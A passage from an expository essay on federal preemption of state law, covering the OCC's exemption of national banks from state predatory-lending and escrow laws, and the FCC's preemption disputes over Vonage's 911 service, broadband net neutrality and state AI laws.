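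Four cases can't prove that these features cause strong rules. Congress may have included them in 1967 and 1990 because supporters of regulation were already strong enough to demand them. It also had less reason to write a strict rule for genetically modified food, where the evidence of harm was weak.

The five tests point to different motives in these cases. Northern States needed a federal licence to build its reactor and had its construction permit almost two years before Minnesota set its limits, so it didn't seek federal status as a shield. The exit test doesn't apply because the licence was compulsory. The carmakers' timing closely fits defensive preemption. They opposed regulation until several states threatened it, then asked for a single national rule. But they accepted a law that let California be stricter, which suggests that they mainly feared many different standards.

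The food companies' timing was similar for both laws, but the laws differ on the addition and sequence tests. The nutrition law added real duties and left no gap, which is consistent with the companies wanting uniform labels. The 2016 law required much less than Vermont's and displaced it years before any federal duty began. It is the strongest example of defensive preemption among the four, even though the companies had good scientific reasons for disliking Vermont's label.

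## National banks and state laws against predatory lending

More was at stake in state laws against predatory lending than in Vermont's food labels, whose loss had no measurable effect on anyone's health. In 2004, federal regulators exempted national banks from these lending laws. Other lenders in the same states still had to obey them, so economists could measure the laws' effect more easily by comparing the two groups.

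### State and national charters

In the United States' dual banking system, a bank can get its charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury that charters and supervises national banks. In September 2005 there were 1,846 federally chartered banks and 5,695 state-chartered ones, according to *OCC Preemption Rules* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. State banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A bank can switch charters, but only about 2 percent or fewer did so between 1990 and 2004.

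Congress gives the OCC no money. Fees from national banks covered an average of 96 percent of its budget between 1999 and 2004, and in December 2004 the 20 largest banks paid about 57 percent of those fees. Most state regulators also rely on fees. GAO estimated that one would lose 43 percent of its fee income, and another 39 percent, if its largest bank left. Each regulator therefore has a financial reason to keep large banks satisfied, and the OCC can offer them an exemption from many state laws. The OCC had some protection against the loss of a bank's fees, since it aimed to keep reserves worth 40 to 60 percent of its budget.

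### The OCC's rules of January 2004

Predatory loans have abusive terms that make borrowers more likely to default or that drain the value of their homes. North Carolina passed the first broad state law against them in 1999, and about thirty states had such laws by the end of 2007, according to *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (White, Reid and colleagues). *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2014) explains that the laws required lenders to check that riskier borrowers could repay, and that they limited fees, interest rates and penalties for early repayment. Such penalties can stop a borrower from refinancing an expensive loan.

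Georgia's 2002 law was stricter than most. It let borrowers bring claims against investors who had bought certain loans, and credit rating agencies responded by refusing to rate some bundles of Georgia mortgages. The state softened the law in March 2003. By then National City, an Ohio banking group with a large business in subprime loans (loans to people with weak credit), had asked the OCC to declare that the law did not apply to it. The OCC agreed that summer.

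In January 2004 the OCC extended the exemption to the whole country with two rules. The first exempted national banks from state laws on listed subjects, including mortgage origination, loan disclosures and checking accounts. On other subjects, the OCC would override a state law that "obstructs, impairs, or conditions" a bank's use of its federal powers. State laws on contracts, injuries, debt collection, taxes and zoning generally still applied.

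In the second rule, the OCC claimed exclusive "visitorial powers" over national banks. These are the powers to inspect and supervise a bank, and the OCC said they included enforcing any state laws that still applied to national banks. Both rules also covered operating subsidiaries, companies that a national bank owns and uses for banking business. Many of these subsidiaries were mortgage companies with state licences.

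The OCC added its own lending standard, which its *2004 News Releases* (2004) describes as a "Strong Standard to Keep Predatory Lending out of National Banks". The standard barred national banks from making loans based mainly on a home's foreclosure value without considering whether the borrower could repay. It did not include the states' limits on fees or early-repayment penalties.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the rules changed the law. *National Bank Act Preemption* (2004), a law review article, argues that they clarified existing law without changing its substance. Hawke (2004), then Comptroller of the Currency, told the Senate Banking Committee that the rules furthered the long-standing purposes of the national banking laws. Wilmarth (2004) testified at the same hearing that the preemption was "sweeping", because state laws would apply only if the OCC found that those laws helped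 national banks do business.

Whatever the law had been before the rules, many national bank subsidiaries gave up their state licences afterwards. One state attorney general's office gave GAO a list of 27 that had said they would do so, and officials in another state estimated that 50 to 100 had not renewed theirs. States had had some informal influence over national banks before the rules. In 2002 and 2003, for example, national banks settled two cases with 29 states over telemarketing and the sharing of cardholders' information. Most of the state officials GAO contacted said the rules had limited what they could do for consumers, although others still had good relations with the banks.

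### JPMorgan Chase and HSBC change charters

Two of the largest state banks became national banks later in 2004. The OCC conditionally approved HSBC's move on 23 June. JPMorgan Chase Bank applied on 9 July, and the OCC issued its decision on 13 October, according to the OCC's *Conditional Approval #658* (2004). National banks held an average of about 56 percent of all bank assets from 1992 to 2003. Their share rose to 67 percent in 2004, largely because of these two moves.

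GAO found that charter conversions that year raised the OCC's fee income by about 8 percent, or $23 million, and that one of the two banks accounted for about 98 percent of the increase. One state regulator lost about 30 percent of its revenue when two of its largest banks switched to federal charters.

GAO could not determine whether the January rules had influenced either bank's decision to convert, though the dates suggest that they did. JPMorgan Chase had another reason, because it was merging with Bank One, whose main banks already had national charters. Officials of one large bank, which GAO did not name, said that they had converted after a similar merger because they wanted only one type of charter and the advantages of the federal charter across the whole company. Seven of the ten largest banks already had national charters before HSBC converted, according to American Banker's *Preemption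 Just Piece of the Puzzle*. The article also quoted Hawke as denying that the OCC's rules would upset the balance between the state and federal systems.

Preemption can also weaken state rules for banks that keep their state charters. Even before 2004, 46 states had "parity" laws that could give their own banks the same powers as national banks, and in 11 of them this happened automatically. After the OCC's rules, one state regulator proposed making this automatic in its state too. However, *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (Whalen 2004), an OCC working paper, found that shares in smaller state banking companies tended to do better than expected when the agency announced its decisions after Georgia's law. This suggests investors did not think preemption put those banks at a serious disadvantage.

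### What happened to borrowers

Economists estimated the effect of the 2004 rules by comparing lenders that the rules had freed from state law with lenders whose obligations had not changed. A simple count of defaults would have revealed little about that effect, because defaults on loans made in the following years rose across the country when house prices fell. For illustration, suppose the default rate on national banks' loans rose from 10 to 14 percent in states with strict lending laws and from 10 to 12 percent in states without them. Preemption changed little in the second group, so its two-point rise is an estimate of how much the rate would have risen in the first group without preemption. The other two points of the first group's rise are the estimated effect of preemption.

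Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar found in *Partial deregulation and competition* that, after preemption, national banks in states with anti-predatory-lending laws significantly increased their lending with early-repayment penalties relative to national banks in other states. Lenders that the OCC did not regulate also began to offer riskier contracts in counties where OCC-regulated lenders had larger market shares.

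An earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015), found a similar increase in loans with negative amortisation, whose balance grows because the payments do not cover the interest. It also found that competitors outside the OCC's supervision copied the riskier terms only as far as state law allowed. State law therefore seems to have restrained the lenders that still had to follow it.

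In a companion study, Di Maggio and Kermani estimated that national banks increased their riskier lending by 15 percent between 2004 and 2006, and that house prices rose by 20 percent as a result before collapsing, according to Columbia Business School. The house price estimate is probably the less certain of the two, since cheap credit from many other sources was also pushing prices up.

Riskier terms do not always harm borrowers. Someone who accepts an early-repayment penalty may get a lower interest rate in exchange. Evidence on defaults is therefore important. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) estimated the effect of preemption using differences between state laws and between lenders' regulators. The research first appeared in a 2010 report, *Preemption Effect*, which covered 2.5 million mortgages, according to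 National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds*. After preemption, exempt lenders' fixed-rate refinancing loans were 41 percent more likely to default than before, and their fixed-rate home-purchase loans were 7 percent more likely to.

Those two figures compare loans before and after the rules, so they include some of the general decline in the mortgage market. The comparison with independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, is better evidence. *Preemption Effect* found that the default risk on refinancing loans often rose faster at OCC-regulated lenders than at these companies. It makes sense that the effect was larger for refinancing, because many predatory loans reduced the equity people had in homes they already owned.

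### The OCC's reply

The OCC said in 2004 that predatory lending came from "unregulated financial institutions", not from regulated commercial banks. After the crisis it argued that most subprime loans had come from lenders outside its supervision. Figures from one of its critics, the Center for Responsible Lending, support that claim. *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending* reports that national banks' share of subprime lending rose most in states where they had previously faced stricter laws, from 9 percent in 2004 to 20 percent in 2007. Other lenders still made about four-fifths of the subprime loans in those states.

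The OCC's rules therefore cannot have been the main cause of the subprime boom. State laws did not prevent it either, since independent mortgage companies had to obey them and still made many bad loans. But the OCC's reply does not address whether national banks took more risk than they would have under state law, which is what the studies tested. The evidence that they did is fairly strong. If competitors copied national banks, the banks' share of lending also understates the effect of the rules.

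### Strict rules and strict examiners

A lending law can fail because its rules are weak or poorly enforced, and federal regulators may be better at enforcement. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012, final version 2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found good evidence that federal bank examiners are stricter than state ones. State examiners and federal examiners from the Fed or the FDIC take turns examining state banks on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months. Because both examine the same bank under the same rules, differences in their ratings probably reflect the examiners.

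Seru reports in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks reported more bad loans under federal examiners, and states with more lenient supervision had more bank failures. A later version of the study found that state examiners were more lenient because they cared more about the local economy and had fewer staff and less money. It found no support for corruption as an explanation, such as favours to banks that might later hire the examiner.

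The study has two important limits as evidence about preemption. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that it covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The study left out national banks because the OCC alone examines them, so it shows that the Fed and the FDIC were stricter than the states, but not whether the OCC was. The ratings also measure a bank's financial soundness, not how fairly it treats customers.

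The lending studies concern mortgage rules, which were stricter in the states, so they are compatible with the examination study's finding that federal examiners were stricter. Strict examiners are of limited use when the rules are weak, and after 2004 an OCC examiner could not hold a national bank to a state limit on early-repayment penalties.

The OCC could have claimed sole authority to inspect national banks while leaving the states' lending limits in place for its own examiners to enforce. That might have combined the strengths of both systems, but only if the OCC took state law seriously. Its examiners told GAO that they generally had no procedures for checking compliance with state laws, although OCC officials said they alerted examiners to applicable state requirements.

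### The courts and Congress narrow preemption

The Supreme Court first strengthened the OCC's position in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), holding by five votes to three that Michigan could not license or inspect Wachovia Mortgage, a subsidiary of Wachovia's national bank. The company had become a subsidiary in January 2003 and given up its Michigan registration that spring, months before the OCC issued its general rules. The Court reasoned that a national bank's federal powers included doing business through a subsidiary, so the state had no more control over the subsidiary's mortgage lending than over the bank's own.

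Two years later the Court gave states back part of their power to enforce the law. New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for lending data to see whether they were discriminating by race. The OCC and a bankers' association sued to stop the inquiry. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Court held 5–4 that the state could not demand the banks' records on its own authority, but could sue to enforce state laws that federal law had not displaced. The decision did not restore the state mortgage laws that the OCC had overridden.

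In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress limited preemption in the Dodd-Frank Act. Federal law now overrides a state consumer finance law only if the state law "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's powers, discriminates against national banks, or conflicts with another federal statute. The "significantly interferes" standard comes from *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal law allowing national banks to sell insurance in small towns overrode a Florida law that stopped them from doing so.

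Dodd-Frank also requires the OCC to decide preemption case by case. One decision can cover several states only if their laws have substantively equivalent terms, and the OCC must first consult the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Act created. The OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026) acknowledges that the Act requires "substantial evidence" for each decision and that Congress rejected field preemption. The Act ended operating subsidiaries' exemption from state law, which reversed the main effect of *Watters*. Congress made one of the main protections in the state laws national only after the crisis, when it required mortgage lenders across the country to check that borrowers could repay.

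### Escrow interest and card fees, 2024 to 2026

After 2010, the OCC left preemption disputes to the courts for more than a decade, according to Mondaq's *OCC Preemption Decision and Final Rule Regarding Mortgage Escrow Account State Laws* (2026). The most important dispute concerned escrow accounts, which hold a borrower's money until property taxes and insurance are due. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2 percent interest on these accounts. Bank of America paid none, and a borrower named Alex Cantero sued.

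In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside a federal appeals court's ruling for the bank because the lower court had not assessed how much New York's law interfered with the bank. The Court called for "a practical assessment of the nature and degree of the interference", based on its earlier cases, which do not give a simple rule. For example, New York could not ban national banks from using the word "savings" in advertisements, but Kentucky could make them hand over money from abandoned accounts.

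Lower courts then disagreed. Two appeals courts upheld state escrow laws in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review one of those decisions in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Rule on Interest-on-Escrow Preemption* (2026) reported. But on 5 May, the court that had first heard Cantero's appeal ruled for Bank of America again.

The OCC was already working to settle the question in the banks' favour. In 2025 the Justice Department and the White House asked the public to identify state laws that harmed the national economy, and two bank trade groups named the escrow laws. The OCC proposed to override them that December. In May 2026 it declared that federal law displaced New York's law and thirteen similar ones, including those of Guam and the US Virgin Islands.

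The OCC's *Real Estate Lending Escrow Accounts* (2026) defined a national bank's powers to include deciding whether to pay interest on escrow accounts, so a state law that requires interest conflicts directly with a federal power. The OCC relied on a 1982 Supreme Court case in which a federal regulation prevailed over a California law that took away a choice the regulation gave savings institutions. An agency that can define a company's powers can therefore help create the conflict that displaces state law.

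A reasonable economic argument for the OCC's position is that banks may recover the interest by charging borrowers more elsewhere. One commenter submitted a study of Iowa, which had repealed its escrow law. Banks there had passed on most of the law's cost through higher fees for new mortgages, and fees fell substantially after the repeal. For lower-income borrowers, the extra fees had exceeded the interest. But the OCC did not rely on such data. It held that preemption is a legal question and that it did not have to show that the state laws cost banks money.

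A bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general asked the OCC to withdraw its proposals to preempt state escrow-interest laws (Cozen O'Connor, *States Oppose OCC Escrow Interest Preemption Proposals*). In August 2026, ten states sued in federal court in Oregon (Hinshaw, *Ten State Attorneys General Seek to Invalidate OCC Mortgage Escrow Rule*, 2026), arguing that the OCC violated the limits Congress set after 2008 (Law & Crime, 2026). Courts do not have to defer to the OCC on preemption, because Dodd-Frank reduced the weight of its decisions (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Round Two in Cantero*, 2026). In October, the Supreme Court asked the Trump administration whether it should hear a group of escrow cases (Law360, *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*).

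The OCC has had more success so far against an Illinois law that bans card-processing fees on the tax and tip portions of a payment. A federal judge upheld the core of the law in February 2026, partly because card networks, rather than banks, set the fees. In April the OCC issued a rule stating that national banks may charge fees that someone else has set, and an order declaring the Illinois law preempted. An appeals court then set aside the ruling and told the judge to consider the OCC's new position (Latham & Watkins, *OCC Preempts Illinois Interchange Fee Law*, 2026). By June a court had issued a permanent injunction against the law, and Illinois had postponed it (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Interchange Fee Law Maxes Out After Permanent Injunction and Legislative Postponement*, 2026).

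### How much did banks want to escape state law?

National City asked the OCC for an exemption within months of Georgia's law taking effect, which is the best evidence on timing. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC are weaker examples because other business reasons could explain their moves. The escrow laws were many years old when the trade groups complained about them in 2025, so the banks were probably responding to recent court cases and a sympathetic administration more than to a new threat from the states.

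Banks had reason to want uniform rules. A large state bank operating in several states told GAO that it had to adapt its products, forms and staff training to each state's requirements. But a national bank could have operated uniformly by following the strictest state's mortgage limits everywhere. Instead, national banks made more loans with early-repayment penalties where state laws had restricted those penalties, which suggests that they also valued the weaker rule. There is no sign that they would have supported the OCC's standard as a minimum that states could exceed.

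The addition test gives a similar result. The 2004 standard required less than the state laws it displaced, and the 2026 escrow rule lets each bank decide what interest, if any, to pay on escrow accounts. The OCC's lending standard took effect together with the preemption, so there was no gap like the one after the food-label law. The sequence test therefore slightly favours the 2004 rules, although a weak rule that takes effect on time may protect borrowers little better than a late one.

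The evidence is mixed on whether lenders change their licences or charters in response to preemption. Dozens of mortgage subsidiaries gave up their state licences when the OCC told them they could, so they valued freedom from state supervision. But JPMorgan Chase and HSBC kept their national charters after Dodd-Frank narrowed preemption. They may have valued the charter for other reasons, or found the remaining preemption sufficient.

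The five tests were designed for companies, but the OCC also had a motive to preempt state laws. Its budget depends on fees from banks that can choose another regulator, and preemption makes its charter more attractive to them. Hawke and his successors may have sincerely believed that national banks needed uniform rules, but an agency in that position is poorly placed to judge how far its charter should override state protections.

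## Internet telephony and broadband

When the OCC displaced state mortgage laws in 2004, it put a federal lending standard into force the same day. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and other communications services, has twice tried to displace state rules without an equivalent federal rule ready. The courts upheld the first attempt, on internet telephone calls, but struck down the second, on broadband, because the FCC had given up its own power to regulate broadband.

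Both disputes involve the distinction between telecommunications services and information services in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A telecommunications service carries a customer's information unchanged between points the customer chooses, as a traditional telephone line does. Both the FCC and the states can regulate its provider as a common carrier, which must serve the public on reasonable terms. An information service lets customers store, process or retrieve information, and the FCC has long left such services largely unregulated.

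### Minnesota's order to Vonage

Vonage sold telephone service that ran over a customer's broadband connection. Customers could use it anywhere in the world and could have a number from a distant area code, and Vonage said it did not know where its callers were. In July 2003 the Minnesota Department of Commerce complained that the company was offering telephone service without following state rules. The state's utilities commission agreed on 11 September and gave Vonage 30 days to comply. The company would have to obtain a state certificate, file a public list of its prices and terms, and provide and help fund 911 emergency service.

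Eleven days later Vonage asked the FCC to override the order. It also sued, and in October 2003 a federal court blocked Minnesota from enforcing the order.

The FCC's *Vonage Holdings Corporation Petition for Declaratory Ruling*, which took effect on 12 November 2004, overrode Minnesota's order. States normally regulate calls within their borders and the FCC regulates the rest, but Vonage had no practical way to tell the two apart. A customer with a Minnesota number and billing address might be calling from Los Angeles. Minnesota's rules would therefore also apply to interstate calls, where the FCC found that they conflicted with federal policy. The FCC had stopped requiring certificates and price lists from competitive telephone companies, and it did not require them from information services. The conflict existed whichever kind of service Vonage offered, so the FCC did not decide which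 it was.

The FCC had no 911 rule of its own for internet calls. Minnesota would certify a company only after approving a 911 plan comparable to the local telephone company's. Vonage said it could not meet that condition because it could not locate callers accurately and in some places lacked access to the lines that carry 911 calls to emergency centres. The FCC treated the condition as a barrier to entry and overrode it along with the rest. It said it expected Vonage to keep working on emergency calls, and noted that a federal court in New York had ordered the company to maintain its existing 911 service.

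Two of the five commissioners accepted the result but objected to leaving safety for later. One of them, Jonathan Adelstein, wrote that overriding state safety efforts "without clear federal direction takes us into a dangerous territory". Even Kathleen Abernathy, who fully supported the order, conceded that the FCC would ideally have settled both questions together, but she thought state regulation and the resulting lawsuits made it urgent to establish federal authority first.

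### The 911 gap

On 2 February 2005, intruders shot Peter and Sosamma John in their Houston home while their daughter Joyce tried unsuccessfully to call 911 on the family's Vonage line. Both parents survived. The Johns had not specifically requested 911 service when they signed up, according to Bloomberg News's *Texas Sues Vonage After Crime Victim Unable to Call 911* (2005).

Texas sued Vonage on 22 March for not making clear that customers had to activate 911 dialling. The state sought $20,000 per violation under its deceptive trade practices law, according to the Associated Press' *Vonage sued over unclear information on 911 access*. Michigan's attorney general later threatened a similar suit, as Internet News' *State to Target Vonage 911 Services* reported. States could still bring these cases because the FCC had left in place their general fraud and advertising laws. But such a suit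 could make Vonage describe its emergency service honestly without requiring the company to improve it.

The FCC adopted a national rule on 19 May, after hearing from people whose 911 calls had failed. One was Cheryl Waller of Florida, whose daughter died at 113 days old when Waller could not reach 911. Waller told the commissioners that the 120 days they planned to give companies was a week longer than her daughter had lived, according to RCR Wireless News' *VoIP carriers must offer E911*.

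The FCC's *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) applied to any internet telephone service that could both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them. Companies had to send every 911 call to the caller's local emergency centre through the dedicated 911 network, with a call-back number and the customer's registered address. Emergency calling had to be a standard feature that customers could not decline. Companies also had to let customers update their address, warn them when 911 might not work, and provide warning stickers for the equipment. The FCC refused to shield companies from liability under state law when emergency calls failed.

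| Date | Event | Days since preemption |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2004 | FCC order overriding Minnesota takes effect | 0 |
| 2 February 2005 | Houston shooting | 82 |
| 22 March 2005 | Texas sues Vonage | 130 |
| 19 May 2005 | FCC adopts its own 911 rule | 188 |
| 29 July 2005 | Companies must warn customers about limits on 911 | 259 |
| 28 November 2005 | Companies must deliver 911 calls as the rule requires | 381 |

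There was thus no federal 911 rule for about six months, and no federal duty to deliver 911 calls for just over a year. The FCC's order probably did not cause the failure in Houston, since Minnesota's rules did not cover Texas and a court had blocked them before the FCC acted. But the FCC had argued that Vonage would have to follow Minnesota's rules for all its callers because it could not sort them by state. If so, an enforceable Minnesota 911 duty would have pushed Vonage either to build emergency calling for the whole country or to stop selling the service. The FCC also said in its order that comparable rules in other states would be preempted.

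Stopping the service would also have had a downside, since internet calls were cheap. Vonage's difficulty in complying was partly real. At the November 2005 deadline, only 26 percent of its customers had full 911 service, according to CBS News' *Online Phone Co. On Hold*. Vonage blamed competitors that controlled the 911 network. Jeff Pulver, who ran another internet calling company, had complained in May that the FCC was regulating newcomers without requiring traditional telephone companies to connect them.

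That can't be the whole explanation, because a rival, SunRocket, had equipped 96 percent of its customers, though it had only about a twentieth as many as Vonage. The FCC had told companies to stop taking new customers where they could not provide full 911 service. Vonage planned to keep signing them up anyway, according to Mark (2005), in *Vonage Markets on Despite FCC E911 Order*.

Five other internet telephone companies challenged the deadline and lost. In *Nuvio Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit pointed out that a technical solution had been on sale before the FCC adopted the rule, and that Vonage had agreed to use it across Verizon's territory. The court also noted that companies had been sending emergency calls to administrative lines that were not staffed or designed to handle them.

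In March 2007, the Eighth Circuit upheld the FCC's preemption of Minnesota's rules in *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission*. The court deferred to the FCC's finding that Vonage could not practically separate calls within a state from other calls. It did not decide whether the same reasoning applied to cable companies' telephone services, which customers use from a fixed address.

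### Why the FCC could not block state broadband rules

Vonage had wanted the FCC to claim at least enough authority over its service to exclude the states, but broadband providers spent years trying to get the FCC to give up authority over theirs. In 2015 the FCC classified them as common carriers so that it could enforce net neutrality, the principle that a provider should not block or slow lawful websites or charge them for faster delivery. The providers challenged the classification in court and lost.

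In 2018, under new leadership, the FCC classified broadband as an information service again and repealed most of the rules. Its order also barred states from imposing any rule the FCC had repealed or chosen not to adopt, or any stricter rule on the subjects the order addressed. Verizon and Comcast had asked the FCC in 2017 to preempt state rules.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order's new classification but struck down its blanket preemption by two votes to one. The majority found no power from Congress that would let the FCC displace state law. The FCC has extensive power over common carriers, but it had just decided that broadband providers were not common carriers. It also has "ancillary" power to make rules that help it carry out its specific duties, which it had used for the 911 rule in 2005, but it did not rely on that power to justify preempting the states.

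The FCC instead used its argument from the Vonage case that nobody could separate broadband traffic within a state from interstate traffic. The majority answered that this argument only lifts the rule keeping the FCC out of communications within a single state, and does not create authority over a service the FCC otherwise lacks power to regulate. The FCC also cited Congress's stated policy that the internet should remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", but a statement of policy does not give an agency power to enforce it. The majority concluded that the FCC cannot preempt state law in an area it has no authority to regulate.

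Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point, arguing that if Congress let the FCC choose light regulation for a national network, it must also have let the FCC stop states from undoing that choice. His practical concern was reasonable, because a large state's rules can affect how a provider runs its network elsewhere, but Congress had not clearly given the FCC the power he described. The majority left courts to decide, case by case, whether a particular state law conflicted with the 2018 order.

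The court also found that the FCC had again paid too little attention to emergency services. During a California wildfire in 2018, Verizon slowed a Santa Clara County fire department's data connection. Verizon called this a customer service mistake that had nothing to do with net neutrality, but the court still told the FCC to consider what its repeal meant for public safety.

### California and New York keep their laws

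California had passed its own net neutrality law in September 2018. After *Mozilla*, the providers' trade groups could no longer rely on the blanket preemption, so they argued that the law conflicted with the federal decision to regulate broadband lightly. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law. It held that the FCC had given up the authority to impose net neutrality rules, so California's law did not obstruct any exercise of federal power. The court also rejected field preemption because the Communications Act leaves states a role in regulating communications.

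California's law affected other states. AT&T had let companies pay to exempt their content from customers' data limits. In 2021 it ended the scheme nationwide, saying that internet traffic crosses state borders. The providers therefore had some basis for complaining that California was setting a national rule, though AT&T had its own reasons to blame the law.

New York's 2021 law regulated broadband prices, requiring providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for no more than $15 a month or a faster one for no more than $20. A district court blocked the law, but the Second Circuit ruled 2–1 for the state in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024). The majority found no sign that Congress had reserved broadband pricing for the federal government, and held that the FCC could not bar states from regulating prices after giving up its own authority to do so.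 The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024, and New York began enforcing the law the following month. AT&T then stopped selling its wireless home internet service in the state.

In April 2024 the FCC reversed itself again, restoring common-carrier status and federal net neutrality rules, and the providers sued once more. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit set the new rules aside, holding that broadband is an information service under the 1996 Act. The judges decided this for themselves because the Supreme Court had told courts to stop deferring to agencies on unclear statutes.

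The Sixth Circuit's ruling removed the federal rules and left California's and New York's laws in place. Because the FCC can no longer regain common-carrier authority over broadband by reversing its position, providers have more lasting freedom from FCC regulation. But the FCC also can't use that authority to override state laws, which was the most obvious way for it to protect providers from them.

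A cable industry group has argued that the FCC can use new rules meant to speed up network construction to stop states from regulating broadband prices, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*.

One appeals court has blocked state regulation of a company's service without requiring active federal regulation in its place. Charter, a cable company, moved its internet telephone customers to a new affiliate, and Minnesota again objected. The FCC had still not decided how to classify such services. In the Eighth Circuit's *Charter Advanced Services (MN), LLC v. Lange* (2018), two of the three judges classified Charter's service as an information service because it converted calls between internet and traditional telephone formats. They held that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with "the federal policy of nonregulation".

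Judge Steven Grasz pointed out in dissent that the conversion happened in a box inside the customer's home. A traditional telephone company that did the same conversion outside the home remained heavily regulated, so it could escape much of that regulation by moving the conversion inside.

Next TV's *Court Boosts FCC Case in State Net Neutrality Fight* treated the *Charter* decision as a big help to the FCC against state net neutrality laws. A year later, *Mozilla* reached the opposite result on broadband. The Supreme Court declined to review *Charter* on 21 October 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lipschultz v. Charter Advanced Services, LLC*. *Charter* still binds federal courts in the seven states of the Eighth Circuit. Elsewhere, a company that escapes federal regulation can't count on federal law to block state regulation.

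### Congress and mobile phones in 1993

Congress can protect a company from state regulation where the FCC could not. In 1993, it took away the states' power to regulate "the entry of or the rates charged by" mobile carriers. The FCC cited this exemption in the Vonage order, arguing that internet calling resembled mobile service more than a traditional telephone line, but Congress had not written an exemption for internet calling.

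The 1993 law differed from the FCC's broadband order in other ways. It treated mobile carriers as common carriers. The FCC could excuse them from many of the usual duties, but not from charging reasonable prices or answering customers' complaints. States kept the power to regulate "other terms and conditions" of service, such as billing practices. A state that already regulated mobile prices could ask the FCC for permission to continue, and its rules stayed in force until the FCC decided. Several states applied, including California and New York, and the FCC turned them all down in 1995.

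Mobile prices fell over the following years, but preemption was only one possible reason. The same 1993 law let the FCC auction airwaves, which brought new competitors into the market. In 1996, the FCC began requiring mobile carriers to support 911.

Congress could settle the broadband dispute by barring state price or net neutrality rules directly, or by giving the FCC power to override them. It could do so even while leaving broadband largely free of federal regulation, as it did with airlines in 1978.

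The FCC is in a stronger position with traditional telephone lines, where it still has common-carrier authority. According to *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026), AT&T asked the FCC earlier in 2026 to preempt California's rules on retiring copper telephone lines, and the FCC chairman circulated a draft order to do so in October.

### The FCC and state AI laws

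The FCC has also considered preempting state AI laws. President Trump told it to examine them in his AI action plan of July 2025, and in September it raised preemption in two proceedings on building communications networks. In the wired network proceeding, it asked whether state limits on AI were "effectively prohibiting" telecommunications service. In the wireless proceeding, it asked the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority, according to Regulatory Oversight.

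Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC preempt state requirements that effectively prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service. Industry groups urged the FCC to read the section broadly enough to cover many state AI rules, PYMNTS reported. State attorneys general replied, in comments published by the California Attorney General, that section 253 does not cover AI because AI is a kind of software and an information service. They argued that the industry's reading would let the FCC "regulate the entire economy, from self-driving cars to the practice of law", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*.

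On most AI laws, the attorneys general have the better argument. *Mozilla* was decided on the FCC's lack of authority over an information service, and the FCC has even less connection to a company that trains AI models than to one that runs a broadband network. The Congressional Research Service had already concluded that the FCC can preempt state law on a communications service only if it has jurisdiction over that service, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). Section 253 might still allow preemption of a narrow state rule, such as one that stopped a telephone company from using AI to manage its network.

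In December 2025, after an executive order on state AI laws, FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced that the agency would consider another approach, a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). If the standard and the preemption took effect together, they would avoid a gap like the one over 911. But the FCC would first need power from Congress to regulate AI developers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed objections in both network proceedings (EPIC, 2026) and was still contesting federal preemption efforts in late November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

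### What the companies wanted

Vonage's timing closely fits defensive preemption, since it went to the FCC eleven days after Minnesota's order. The sequence test also counts against Vonage. In August 2004 it asked the FCC to decide quickly whether its service was interstate, without first deciding what kind of service it was and therefore which federal rules might apply, and the FCC's order added no duties at first. Still, Vonage had a real difficulty with state-by-state rules because it could not tell which state a caller was in, and it was working on 911 before the FCC required it to. It probably cared more about avoiding regulation as a telephone company than about avoiding having to handle emergency calls.

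Charter's motive is clearer, because the Eighth Circuit wrote that the company moved its customers to the new affiliate "for the purpose of decreasing its state regulatory burden". This reverses the exit test, since Charter reorganised itself to get the shield.

The broadband case differs because the providers' original aim can't have been to escape state regulation. They opposed common-carrier status in 2015, before the states had passed the laws at issue. They challenged it again in 2024, while they were fighting New York's price cap, even though common-carrier status could have given the FCC authority to override the cap. The FCC showed little interest in doing so, which made the status less valuable as a shield, but the providers' choice still suggests that they were more concerned about avoiding FCC regulation than state regulation. They opposed net neutrality even as a national rule,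 so they would hardly have accepted it as a federal floor that states could exceed.

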